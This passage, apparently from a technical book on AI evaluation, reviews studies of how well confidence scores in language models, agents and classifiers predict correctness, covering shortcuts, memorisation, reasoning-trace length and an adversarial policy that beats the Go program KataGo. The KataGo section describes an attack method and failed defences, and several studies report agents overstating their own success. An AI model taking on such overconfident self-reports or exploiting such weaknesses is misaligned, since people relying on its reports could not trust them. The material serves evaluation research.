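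In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) studied discrimination in newer models. Lee gave six models three short handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?", written by a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The models had to match each answer to its writer and state their confidence. The teenager's answer was the most formal and the oldest writer's the most casual, so judging age by style leads to mistakes. Five of the models were at or near the frontier in mid-2026, and the sixth, GPT-4o from 2024, served as a comparison.

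The table gives accuracy and confidence when the models saw the texts without any background. The correlation between confidence and being right also includes three other versions of the prompt, which mentioned a college exam, mentioned a survey, or reminded the model that people adapt their style to their readers.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.119 |
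| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.143 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.015 |

Random matching would score 33%. Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the difference was slight. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 showed no detectable relation between confidence and accuracy, and the other three models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. With those three, a user who sent low-confidence answers to a human checker and accepted the rest would have done worse than chance.

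GPT-5.6 Sol resembles model C in the worked example. Its average confidence was within about a point of its accuracy, but its confidence in a particular answer didn't help predict whether that answer was right. Claude Fable 5's average confidence was 27 points below its accuracy, but its confidence tended to be higher when its answers were right.

The study is too narrow to show how these models behave elsewhere. Its thousands of answers all concern the same three texts, on one topic and in one language. A negative correlation could arise because a model gives its highest confidence to the one text it usually misjudges. Confidence also varied little within each model. DeepSeek V4's had a standard deviation of only 5 points, which leaves little variation that could correlate with correctness. Lee presents the work as a case study and does not estimate how common the problem is. The study does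 show that recent models can state high confidence throughout a task on which they do no better than guessing.

### Agents that forecast their own success

Developers increasingly use language models as *agents*, which work through a task in many steps with tools such as a search engine or a command line. Judging single steps makes less sense here, because many different routes can lead to a solution. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) instead defines the right confidence at step t as the probability of eventual success given everything so far:

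c_t ≈ P(Y = 1 | h_t)

Y is 1 if the agent eventually completes the task, and h_t is the history up to step t, including the agent's actions and their results.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such forecasts on 100 programming tasks, which required changes to about four files on average. One agent wrote the solution, and another agent built on the same model estimated the chance that it worked. The estimating agent could read the code but not run it. After reading the finished solution, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted success 73% of the time on average, against a true rate of 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% against 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% against 27%. The estimates were also poor at telling good solutions from bad, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58.

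Forecasts made before any work began had slightly higher AUROCs for all three models, ranging from 0.53 to 0.64. With 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance, but one case suggests how seeing a solution might make an estimate less accurate. Before work began on a change to a web browser, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success, because the correct name of a setting would be hard to know without looking it up. After reading a plausible-looking solution, the agent raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

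Calibration and discrimination also moved in opposite directions during the work. A quarter of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5's estimates had an ECE of 0.31 and an AUROC of 0.62. By the halfway point, the ECE had improved to 0.19 but the AUROC had fallen to 0.52. The estimates had dropped towards the true success rate, but for successful and failing attempts alike.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked the estimating agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 but did not improve the AUROC. A standard statistical correction, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed success, lowered the ECE to 0.01. It cannot improve discrimination, because it keeps the estimates in the same order. With an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected estimates would have to stay close to 35% for most tasks, which is nearly what model C does. For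 Claude Opus 4.5, the search for bugs seemed to add information, since the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, studied a similar question in earlier models. On 1,140 short programming tasks, every model overestimated its success, though most could rank the tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, except in the Claude family. On longer tasks, the models gave a new forecast after every tool use. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, whereas Kaddour and colleagues saw Claude's confidence fall. The studies used different tasks and models, and Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself instead of a second agent that read its progress. Whether confidence rises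 or falls during a task may therefore depend on how the evaluator asks.

Overconfidence leads to poor decisions even when a model acts sensibly on its estimates. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts that paid $1 for a solved task and cost $1 for a failure. Because the gain and loss are equal, a model should accept whenever its chance of success is above 50%. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half. Models made roughly rational choices given their own forecasts, but the forecasts were too high. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts and made almost no profit. After failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose even though its AUROC did not.

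Forecasts can be much better at the end of a search for information than halfway through. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five open-weight models on research questions that took an average of 14 to 32 steps, depending on the question set. Stated confidence at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85. The confidence levels were still far too high, with an ECE of 0.34, so the models were in this respect closer to D than to C. Halfway through, stated confidence averaged 77%, but only 31% of the attempts went on to succeed, and no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60.

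The researchers attribute the weak early forecasts to agents changing direction. On one set of web-research questions, agents dropped their line of search and tried another at least once in 87% of attempts. Before a switch, an agent's confidence was about a plan it would abandon. After the last switch, the correlation between confidence and success rose from below 0.15 to between 0.3 and 0.5. Agents working at a command line switched less often, perhaps because their commands change files and make it harder to start over. Their halfway forecasts were better, with AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.78.

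Feedback may explain why these final forecasts were so much better than those in Kaddour and colleagues' study. A search agent can often find a page that confirms its answer, and an agent at a command line gets back the results of its commands. Kaddour and colleagues' estimating agents could judge the code only by how it looked. This explanation is a conjecture, since no experiment has compared the set-ups, but it fits Kahneman and Klein's emphasis on feedback in human expertise.

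An agent can also get a high AUROC by recognising which tasks are difficult, even if it can't tell how a particular attempt is going. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* warns that scores pooled over many tasks mix these two abilities. Suppose an agent attempts 50 easy tasks with a 90% success rate and 50 hard ones with a 10% success rate, and always claims 90% confidence on the easy tasks and 10% on the hard ones. Its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.90, but within each group its AUROC is only 0.5. An evaluator who wants to know which solved problems rest on a sound method needs confidence scores that discriminate between attempts at similarly difficult tasks, and a pooled score can't show whether they do.

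### Stated confidence and token probability

Stated confidence did better than token probability in the research tasks. Li, Yu and colleagues compared it with several measures based on the probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote, including perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to the model that produced it. For Kimi K2.6, the largest of the five models, final stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.82, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for perplexity. This is unsurprising for long tasks, because an agent's final step can report a failed search in very predictable words.

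Stated confidence and token probabilities are closer in calibration on short questions. Michael and colleagues compared them for GPT-4o and two Llama models, using the probability of the token for the chosen option, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the options added up to 100%. If a model gave 60% to "A", 20% to the other letters together and the rest to irrelevant tokens, its rescaled confidence in A would be 75%. The two had similar expected calibration errors (ECEs), with stated confidence doing slightly better, and the token probabilities tended to be higher.

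The comparison was somewhat unfair to token probability, because the models had written out their reasoning before choosing. Once the text contains "the answer should be C", the token "C" is almost certain to follow, however doubtful the reasoning was. Its probability then measures agreement with the previous sentence. An evaluator using token probabilities should therefore read them before the model states an answer in its reasoning.

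One weakness of stated confidence is that models round it. On LifeEval, 91% of the chat models' stated figures and 61% of the reasoning models' were multiples of 5%, compared with fewer than 1% of token probabilities. Rounding produces ties, and each tie between a right and a wrong answer counts only half towards the AUROC. But stated confidence is available for any model that can reply, whereas many companies reveal token probabilities only in part or not at all.

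### What a user can conclude from a calibrated answer

If a model is well calibrated on a certain kind of question, a user can treat an answer given with 80% confidence as having about an 80% chance of being right. For many decisions, that is enough to work out whether to act on the answer. Acting produces a net gain on average if the probability of being right is above L / (G + L), where G is the gain from a right answer and L is the loss from a wrong one. When the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 90%, so the user should check the 80% answer first. If the model's confidence were 20 points too high, the user would act on some answers that were worth checking.

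Someone who only has to choose which answers to check needs discrimination more than calibration. In Li, Yu and colleagues' study, the confidence figures were badly inflated, but 95% of the finished attempts with a final confidence below 80% had failed. Flagging attempts below that threshold caught only 46% of all the failures, because many failed attempts still ended with high confidence.

A calibrated probability describes a group of answers, and it holds only for groups similar to the one on which the evaluator measured calibration. Suppose a test is half trivia and half logic puzzles, and a model claims 80% confidence in every answer. If it gets 95% of the trivia and 65% of the puzzles right, its ECE on the whole test is 0. A user who asks only for help with puzzles will find it wrong 35% of the time, even if every puzzle resembles those in the test. Measuring calibration separately for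 each kind of question solves this problem if the evaluator knows which kinds to separate. For a model that relies on a shortcut, these are the questions where the misleading cue agrees with the right answer and the questions where it does not.

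## Confidence when a system relies on a shortcut or on memory

Training can teach a classifier exactly how reliable its shortcut is. Suppose that the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures, and that a classifier uses only the background. Let q be the probability it gives to the label that goes with the background. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label, which here averages

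penalty(q) = −0.95 × ln q − 0.05 × ln(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest when the classifier's confidence, q, satisfies 0.95 / q = 0.05 / (1 − q), which gives q = 0.95. Training therefore pushes the classifier's confidence to 95%, the share of pictures in which the background points to the right label.

This classifier is right on 95% of new pictures from the same source. A second classifier relies on the bird itself and is wrong only on the 5% of birds that look like the other kind. Both report 95% confidence on every picture, and both have an ECE of 0, an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.048.

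The two classifiers' results differ only when the backgrounds change. A landbird on water gives the background classifier the same cue as a waterbird on water, so its confidence stays at 95% however often the cue is misleading. The table shows its results. The results of the classifier that uses the bird remain those in the first row.

| Pictures in which the background matches | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence | Brier score |
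|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 points | 0.048 |
| 80% | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 0.183 |
| 50% | 95% | 50% | 45 points | 0.453 |
| 5% | 95% | 5% | 90 points | 0.858 |

Even on familiar data, the background classifier's 95% accuracy averages 100% on matching pictures and 0% on mismatched ones. Real classifiers are less extreme, but their accuracy can also vary widely between groups. In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour was correlated with gender. It got 95.2% right on average but only 45.6% in its worst group. A network that read chest X-rays got 90.8% right on average and 22.0% in its worst group. If these networks were calibrated overall and equally confident in every group, they would be overconfident by about 50 and 69 percentage points in their worst groups.

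### When outputs are identical

The bird example illustrates a more general argument. If two models give the same answers with the same confidence on every test question, any measure an evaluator computes from those outputs, including one not yet invented, will have the same value for both models. By Bayes' theorem, the likelihood ratio is then 1, so the measure cannot shift the odds that one model is robust and the other brittle.

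ECE, AUROC and the Brier score can fail to distinguish two classifiers even when their outputs differ. These metrics use only the confidence in each answer and whether it was right, so they are the same for the two bird classifiers, which make mistakes on different pictures. An evaluator who looked at the mistakes would learn more, since every picture the background classifier got wrong has a mismatched background. But if the test contained only typical birds on matching backgrounds, the two classifiers would give identical outputs and make no mistakes.

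Confidence may still be useful in practice despite this argument, because real networks rarely give identical outputs. A brittle network might have slightly lower confidence than a robust one, but only experiments can show whether it does. An evaluator can also gather evidence beyond a single model's outputs on a single test, for example by comparing several networks, examining a network's internal activity, or measuring how its confidence shifts when the input changes.

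### Calibration under distribution shift

Confidence would be a useful warning if it fell whenever accuracy did. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) by comparing several ways of estimating uncertainty on data that they shifted by increasing amounts. Calibration generally worsened as the shift grew, and good calibration on ordinary test data did not guarantee good calibration on shifted data. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks held up best on most measures.

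The 2026 position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* makes a similar claim about language models, describing their self-assessments as less reliable when the data shifts, even where they are informative on familiar data. It attributes the weakness of stated confidence to training on text, from which a model learns how people express confidence, not how often they are right. That may be part of the reason, but the background classifier learned precisely how often it was right and still became overconfident by 45 points, because what it learned was true only of the pictures it trained on.

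A correction curve does not remove the problem. If the developer fits it to pictures from the same source as the training data, it leaves the background classifier's confidence unchanged, because that confidence already matches the classifier's accuracy on those pictures. A curve fitted to pictures with random backgrounds would correctly lower the confidence to 50%. But the developer would need labelled pictures with random backgrounds to fit that curve, and the classifier's accuracy on them would already have revealed the shortcut.

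Confidence may behave differently when a change removes the cue instead of making it misleading. The training data does not determine how the background classifier should label a bird on a plain grey background, so its confidence might fall, or the classifier might choose a label arbitrarily. A single network's confidence does not show which of its answers are arbitrary in this way, but comparing several networks can.

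### Disagreement between networks trained alike

Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, tested such a comparison with handwritten digits. They left out the zeros and sorted the rest into three classes (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9). They then made four training sets, colouring none, 50%, 95% or all of the images. They coloured the whole image red for the first class, green for the second and blue for the third, so a network could classify a coloured image from its colour alone. On each set they trained three small networks that differed only in their random seed.

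The networks then had to classify black-and-white zeros. None of the three classes is correct for a zero, so a well-behaved network should be unsure. To separate two reasons for doubt, the researchers used entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. Here it runs from 0, for a prediction that puts everything on one class, to 1, for an even three-way split:

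disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the single predictions

Suppose each of three networks gives each of three classes a probability of one third. The average prediction is also an even split, so the disagreement is 1 − 1 = 0. Now suppose one network is certain of the first class, another of the second, and the last of the third. The average prediction is the same even split, but the disagreement is 1 − 0 = 1. Someone who saw only the average could not tell three unsure networks from three certain ones that contradict each other.

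When at least 95% of the training images were coloured by class, the result was close to that second case. Each network was almost certain about most of the zeros examined, but the networks chose different classes. Networks trained without colour showed varying amounts of doubt and disagreement, but they rarely disagreed completely about an image. A single network's confidence was therefore misleading, because the networks that had learned least about digits were the most certain about an unfamiliar one. Their accuracy on uncoloured digits from the familiar classes confirms how little they had learned. Wimmer and colleagues report 97% for networks trained without colour, 95% when half the training images had colour, 67% when 95% did and 41% when all did, compared with 33% for guessing.

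Training had probably fixed what red, green and blue meant but not what to do without colour, so the networks' responses differed by chance. Similarly, D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image classifiers scored alike on ordinary photographs but differed on pixelated ones.

The charts cover only the most uncertain fifth of the predictions, so they do not show how common the disagreement was among all the zeros. The effect was weaker when the shortcut was a single coloured pixel. When that pixel appeared in every training image, the networks began to agree again later in training. The disagreement was generally smaller on uncoloured digits from the familiar classes.

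Networks can also agree because they all use the same shortcut, as Wimmer and colleagues point out. If the zeros had been red, all three networks would probably have put them in the first class with high confidence. Disagreement can therefore reveal that a familiar cue is missing, but is less likely to reveal a cue that is present and wrong. An evaluator also needs unfamiliar inputs to produce disagreement, but doesn't need the right answers to them, so the test is cheaper than an ordinary perturbation test. The main expense is training several networks, which few developers could afford for the largest language models.

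### False correlations in language models

Researchers can study shortcuts in language models by inventing the facts that the models learn. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) made up profiles of 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city, a university and an employer. They linked surnames to attributes so that a person had the attribute assigned to their surname with probability ρ, and otherwise had one chosen at random from all the possible values. A surname therefore carried no information about the attribute at ρ = 0 and nearly always predicted it at ρ = 0.9.

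The researchers trained small language models on half of these profiles and asked the models where people were born. Some questions were about people in the training data, and others were about people the researchers had invented by changing the middle name in a real profile. Any birthplace a model gave for an invented person was a fabrication, or *hallucination*. Each detection method had to distinguish these answers from the answers about people in the training data.

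The methods based on confidence included perplexity and the entropy of the next-token probabilities. Others used the network's internal activity, such as a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognise fabricated answers from that activity. Some methods worked well at ρ = 0, but all became much worse as ρ rose. The same happened when the researchers taught the invented facts to SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

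At ρ = 0, an invented person's surname gives no hint of their birthplace, so a model that hasn't learned the birthplace has to spread its probability over many cities. Its low confidence shows that it is guessing. At ρ = 0.9, the model can put about 90% on the city that goes with the surname without having learned anything about the person, so its guess looks much like a remembered fact.

Wang, Dong and colleagues support this with a theorem about kernel regression, a method that predicts from similarity to the training examples. In their model, every example has a label of +1 or −1, and the size of the output serves as confidence. In one region of the data, a cue predicts the label 99% of the time, so the average label there is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, or −0.98 when the cue points to −1. In the other region, both labels are equally likely. Under certain technical conditions, a model can fit every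 training example and still generalise well. As the training set grows, its confidence on new examples then approaches 0.98 in the first region and 0 in the second. A detector that flags low confidence will therefore catch guesses in the second region but miss those in the first, at any threshold below 0.98. A model that only memorised its examples would be easy to check, because it would have no confidence on new ones, but it also couldn't answer new questions.

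Very wide neural networks behave like kernel regression under some training conditions, but applying the theorem to commercial language models is an extrapolation. The theorem is also weaker evidence against confidence than it may seem, because 99% of the guesses in the first region would be right on new data with the same correlation, so confidence of about 99% is well calibrated. As with the background classifier, confidence doesn't show how the model reached its answer, in this case whether it has memorized a fact or infers it from a cue.

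The researchers also looked for the effect in four existing models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, using a set of short factual questions. They couldn't control the correlations in these models' training data, so they estimated them from Wikipedia. They counted the articles that mentioned both the subject of the question and the model's answer, and divided by the number that mentioned at least one. For example, they asked which academic society the computer scientist Sarita Adve was elected to in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The overlap between "computer scientist" and the wrong answer was 0.079, about eight times its overlap with the right one.

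Stated confidence rose with this overlap, and so did the share of ten runs that gave the most common answer. That finding alone is ambiguous, because well-known facts also have a high overlap, and a model should be more confident about them. The researchers found stronger evidence when they tested how well the detection methods told right answers from wrong ones at similar levels of overlap, using the two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. All the methods did worse as the overlap increased, and at the highest level most did barely better than chance.

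Training models to answer "I don't know" did not solve the problem in the experiments with invented people. As ρ increased, the models refused fewer questions about people who were missing from the training data and made more mistakes about the people in it. Models with 100 million parameters and models with a billion both had this problem.

### Looking for shortcuts inside the network

A network's internal activity may still be informative even though the linear probes failed. Wang, Dong and colleagues used their probes to look for signs of a fabricated answer, whereas Zheng and colleagues looked for the shortcut itself. They start with labelled pictures that were not used in training. For each label, they gather pictures that the network correctly gave that label and pictures from other classes that it wrongly gave the same label. They then search the network's internal representation for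 features that these pictures share and that are enough to produce the label. Since the pictures belong to different classes, the shared features are unlikely to define that label's class. In the bird pictures, for instance, the search might find features of water.

The method then retrains the network's last layer so that these features no longer lead to the label. For the hair-colour classifier, accuracy in the worst group rose from 45.6% to 83.4%, while average accuracy fell from 95.2% to 91.4%. An evaluator who compared only average accuracy would have chosen the original version, which was more brittle.

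The search worked best on the pictures about which the network was most confident, as long as there were enough of them, because a strong shortcut produces confident mistakes as well as confident correct answers. High confidence therefore helped show where shortcuts might be, but it was not evidence that they were absent. The method still needs labels and pictures on which the shortcut fails. When Zheng and colleagues used the training data to search the bird pictures, the method brought little improvement because the network already got most of those pictures right.

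### Memorised answers

A model can also be confident because it has memorised a test question and its answer. High confidence is justified for that question, but no longer justified when someone changes the question and leaves enough of the wording to bring back the old answer. The familiar wording is then a shortcut, like the background in the bird pictures.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known logic puzzles. The variants needed the same kind of reasoning but had different details and solutions. Eleven leading language models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the variants. They often reproduced the original solution, or reasoning that no longer fitted the puzzle. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on famous puzzles altered to be trivial.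 Even models trained to reason at length gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time. Every model did better when the researchers moved the trivial versions to a new setting with different wording. The models could therefore solve many of these problems, and the familiar wording had caused some of their mistakes.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on genuine riddles and on new questions that looked like riddles but had plain, literal answers. The models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the imitations. To check for memorisation, the researchers gave the models the first 40% of each genuine riddle. Some models completed as many as 43% of the riddles almost word for word, and those that completed more also tended to answer more of them correctly (rank correlation 0.88). That correlation might partly reflect general ability, since a stronger model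 may memorise more and reason better. But a model that can recite a riddle may also have memorised the answer, so its score on genuine riddles is weak evidence that it can solve them.

Memorisation matters less on broader tests. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) checked 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam with 57 subjects, and found traces of 13.8% of them. When the researchers reworded 100 of the questions to refer to things indirectly, six models' scores fell by an average of 7.0 percentage points, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. Indirect wording can also make a question harder to understand, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

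These accuracy figures show that memory can mislead a model, but they don't compare its confidence with that of a model that relies less on memory. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) came much closer to the check an evaluator needs in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, on 100,000 worked solutions to maths problems, and compared a copy saved after three passes through the data with one saved after ten. The two scored nearly the same on a standard test of school maths problems, but the later copy had memorised far more of its training data.

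| | After 3 passes | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the standard test | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| Accuracy with a neutral sentence added to the prompt | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Average accuracy on six other test sets | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| ECE | 0.145 | 0.204 |

The added sentences were harmless remarks, such as a promise to work through the problem together. They lowered the first copy's score by 1.5 points on average and the second's by 4.0. The second copy was also more overconfident, with most of its predictions above 90% confidence. An evaluator who took high confidence as a sign of mastery would therefore have picked the more brittle copy, a mistake that comparing the copies' calibration would have avoided.

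That result is encouraging for calibration, since the ordinary score did not reveal the problem. But it compares only two copies of one model, and the differences in robustness are small. The second copy even did slightly better on one of the six other test sets. The bird classifiers also show that the pattern is not universal, because a model that relies on a shortcut can be perfectly calibrated on familiar data. Checking calibration may reveal that a model has memorised its training examples, because such a model is more confident on new questions than its accuracy justifies. It may not reveal that a model relies on a cue that works as well on the test as it did in training.

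Another measure separated the two copies much more clearly. Ruan and colleagues calculated the probability each copy assigned to the reference solutions to the test problems, which the copies had not seen. The perplexity of these solutions was about 4.5 times as high for the second copy. Most maths problems can be solved in several ways, and the second copy gave little probability to valid solutions that differed from its own. The copies were right about equally often, so their final answers alone would not have shown this difference. This is consistent with the argument about identical outputs, because the two copies' outputs differed. The measure requires a worked solution to each problem.

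A model's confidence can reveal memorisation more directly if the evaluator changes the context and watches the response. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes such a method, which Zawalski and colleagues published in 2025 under the name CoDeC. The evaluator measures the average log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of a test question, first alone and then after several other questions from the same test:

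Δ = average log-probability with the other questions − average log-probability alone

If the question is new to the model, the other questions usually raise its confidence by showing the format and style, so Δ is positive. If the model has memorised the question, the extra text disrupts its recall, and Δ is negative. The share of questions with a negative Δ estimates how much of the test the model has memorised. This is in effect a small perturbation test that measures confidence instead of accuracy. It can show that a good score is suspect, but not that the skill is brittle, because a model may have memorised a problem it could also solve.

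### A Go program that expected to win

One of the clearest records of a system's confidence before a failure comes from Go, a game in which two players place stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo, a program that far surpasses the best human players, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning from each position, and the program searches possible continuations before it plays.

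Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat the Go program KataGo. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play well above human level. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million. The adversary is generally a poor player and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures.

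In these games, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. The adversary's own estimates were less confident and changed more slowly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues compared KataGo's forecasts with the results and found that, until about 40 to 50 moves from the end, the forecasts were worse in the games it lost than in its games against itself. Anyone relying only on the win estimate would have missed the error for most of the game.

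KataGo's training may explain why the estimate was so high. The network learned to predict who would win when KataGo played itself. If KataGo doesn't recognize that a ring of stones is in danger, neither side will attack it, and the side with the ring may well win. An estimate of 99% could then be accurate for games against itself but badly wrong against an opponent that uses the trick. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, KataGo's estimate is another case of confidence that is accurate only under the conditions of training.

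The Go results also show why agreement between systems can give false reassurance. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs of superhuman strength. People had more success with the same strategy. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and used it to beat both Leela Zero and KataGo. Others have since used it to beat ELF OpenGo and several more programs. Although developers had trained these programs separately, the programs shared a weakness, so comparing their win estimates might not have revealed it.

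KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. A follow-up study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), tested this defence and two others. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original adversary, but after further training against the new version, the adversary won 92% of games. The second defence put KataGo through nine rounds of training against adversaries that kept adapting. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the final version, still beat it in 81% of games at a moderate level of search. The third defence was a Go program with a different type of network, which also lost to attacks on rings of stones.

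These defences let KataGo pass the perturbation test for the attack it had trained against, but they did not make the underlying skill robust. Most of the successful new attacks still used a ring and varied its size, its position or the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues note that these differences are subtle to human players and hardly affect how hard the attack is to stop.

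## Low effort as a sign of mastery or of a shortcut

Skilled people often reach an answer with less work than beginners, as when a chess master recognises a good move at once. Copying a neighbour's answer also takes very little work. A model can save work with a shortcut in the same way, so low effort could come from a robust skill or a brittle one.

Evaluators can measure a language model's effort by the length of its reasoning trace or by how early it commits to its answer. An evaluator can find the point of commitment by interrupting the trace at several points, making the model answer immediately, and checking when it becomes confident in its eventual answer. For an image classifier, which processes a picture in a series of layers, the evaluator can look for the first layer that determines the final label. Trace length and point of commitment can give different results, because a model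 may settle on an answer in its first sentence and still write several pages.

Models tend to write longer traces on hard questions and also get more of those questions wrong. Short traces can therefore look more reliable across a whole test even if length doesn't predict which attempts at a given question succeed. Confidence scores pooled across questions can mislead in the same way. To find out whether length predicts success independently of difficulty, evaluators have to compare several attempts at the same question.

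### Several attempts at the same question

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, made this comparison with four open reasoning models. Each model attempted every question 20 times, and the researchers discarded attempts that ran out of space before the reasoning ended. They then scored each model on its shortest attempt at each question, a random one and the longest. The table gives the average accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

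| Model | Shortest trace | Random trace | Longest trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The shortest trace beat a random one by 2.2 to 15.7 points and the longest by at least 14 points. The gain over a random trace is less certain than the loss from choosing the longest. Each competition had only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points, and in one of the three competitions, QwQ's shortest traces scored 5.6 points lower than random ones. On 198 graduate-level science questions, the shortest traces gained at most 4.0 points, and for DeepSeek-R1 they lost 0.4.

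Long traces may do worse because the model has gone down several wrong paths. Hassid and colleagues counted words that suggest a change of direction, such as "wait" and "alternatively". R1-Distill's correct solutions to the mathematics problems averaged 95 of these words, and its incorrect ones 352. Correct traces usually contained fewer of them even among traces of similar length. The exception was DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics. This pattern suggests that length is mostly a symptom of not finding a good method early. An attempt that does find one can finish quickly, while the others have to keep searching.

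A trace can also be too short. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, ranked ten answers to each question by length, using two 1.5-billion-parameter models and two sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at the second-shortest answer in two of the four combinations of model and problem set and at the fourth-shortest in another, then declined as the answers got longer.

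Length is a poor basis for comparing models, because developers can change it directly. Su and colleagues trained their models to prefer shorter answers without using information about which answers were correct. Most of the reduction in length came from incorrect answers, but correct ones also became 10% to 25% shorter, and accuracy stayed fairly high. So a model with short traces may have had this kind of training, whatever its skill.

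The experiments with repeated attempts are good evidence that a model's shorter attempts at mathematics problems are more often right. They do not show that the model's skill is robust, since nobody changed an irrelevant feature of the problems to see whether the shorter attempts would still be right.

### A confidence score that mostly measures length

If short traces are more often right, any score that falls as traces get longer will appear to detect mistakes. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, found this problem in DeepConf, a method for choosing among several traces by how sure the model was of each token. At every step, DeepConf takes the k most probable next tokens, with probabilities p₁ to p_k, and computes

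token confidence = −(1/k) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_k)

Token confidence is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other candidates have tiny probabilities, whose negative logarithms are large. With only two candidates, for example, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give a confidence of 2.31, while 0.50 and 0.49 give 0.70. Mallappa used 20 candidates. DeepConf averages token confidence over every stretch of 2,048 tokens and scores the trace by its lowest average. It then leaves low-scoring traces out of the majority vote on the model's answers, or stops them before they finish.

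Mallappa had a 1.5-billion-parameter model write 16 traces for each of 500 problems, 200 from competitions and 300 from school mathematics. The AUROC compares right and wrong traces only within the same problem, which removes the effect of problem difficulty. Only 31 of the competition problems and 96 of the school problems had both right and wrong traces among those that finished.

| Score | AUROC, competition problems | AUROC, school problems |
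|---|---|---|
| Length, with shorter traces ranked higher | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| DeepConf after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line predicting the DeepConf score from the logarithm of the trace's length, then subtracted the prediction from each score. What remained was no better than chance at telling right traces from wrong ones. On these problems, the DeepConf score gave no information about a trace's correctness beyond what its length already gave.

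The score depends on length partly because it is a minimum, and a longer trace has more stretches where the average could be low. Longer traces therefore tend to get lower scores even when the model is equally confident in them. If each stretch has a 10% chance of a low average, independently of the others, the chance of a low score is 10% for a trace with one stretch, 27% for one with three, and 41% for one with five.

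This effect arises mainly because confidence drifts slowly, over hundreds or thousands of tokens. Averaging over 2,048 tokens doesn't remove that drift, so the lowest average keeps falling as a longer trace gives confidence more time to drift low. If confidence only varied independently from token to token, the effect would be tiny. Averaging 2,048 independent values shrinks their random variation by a factor of about 45 (the square root of 2,048), so every stretch would have nearly the same average.

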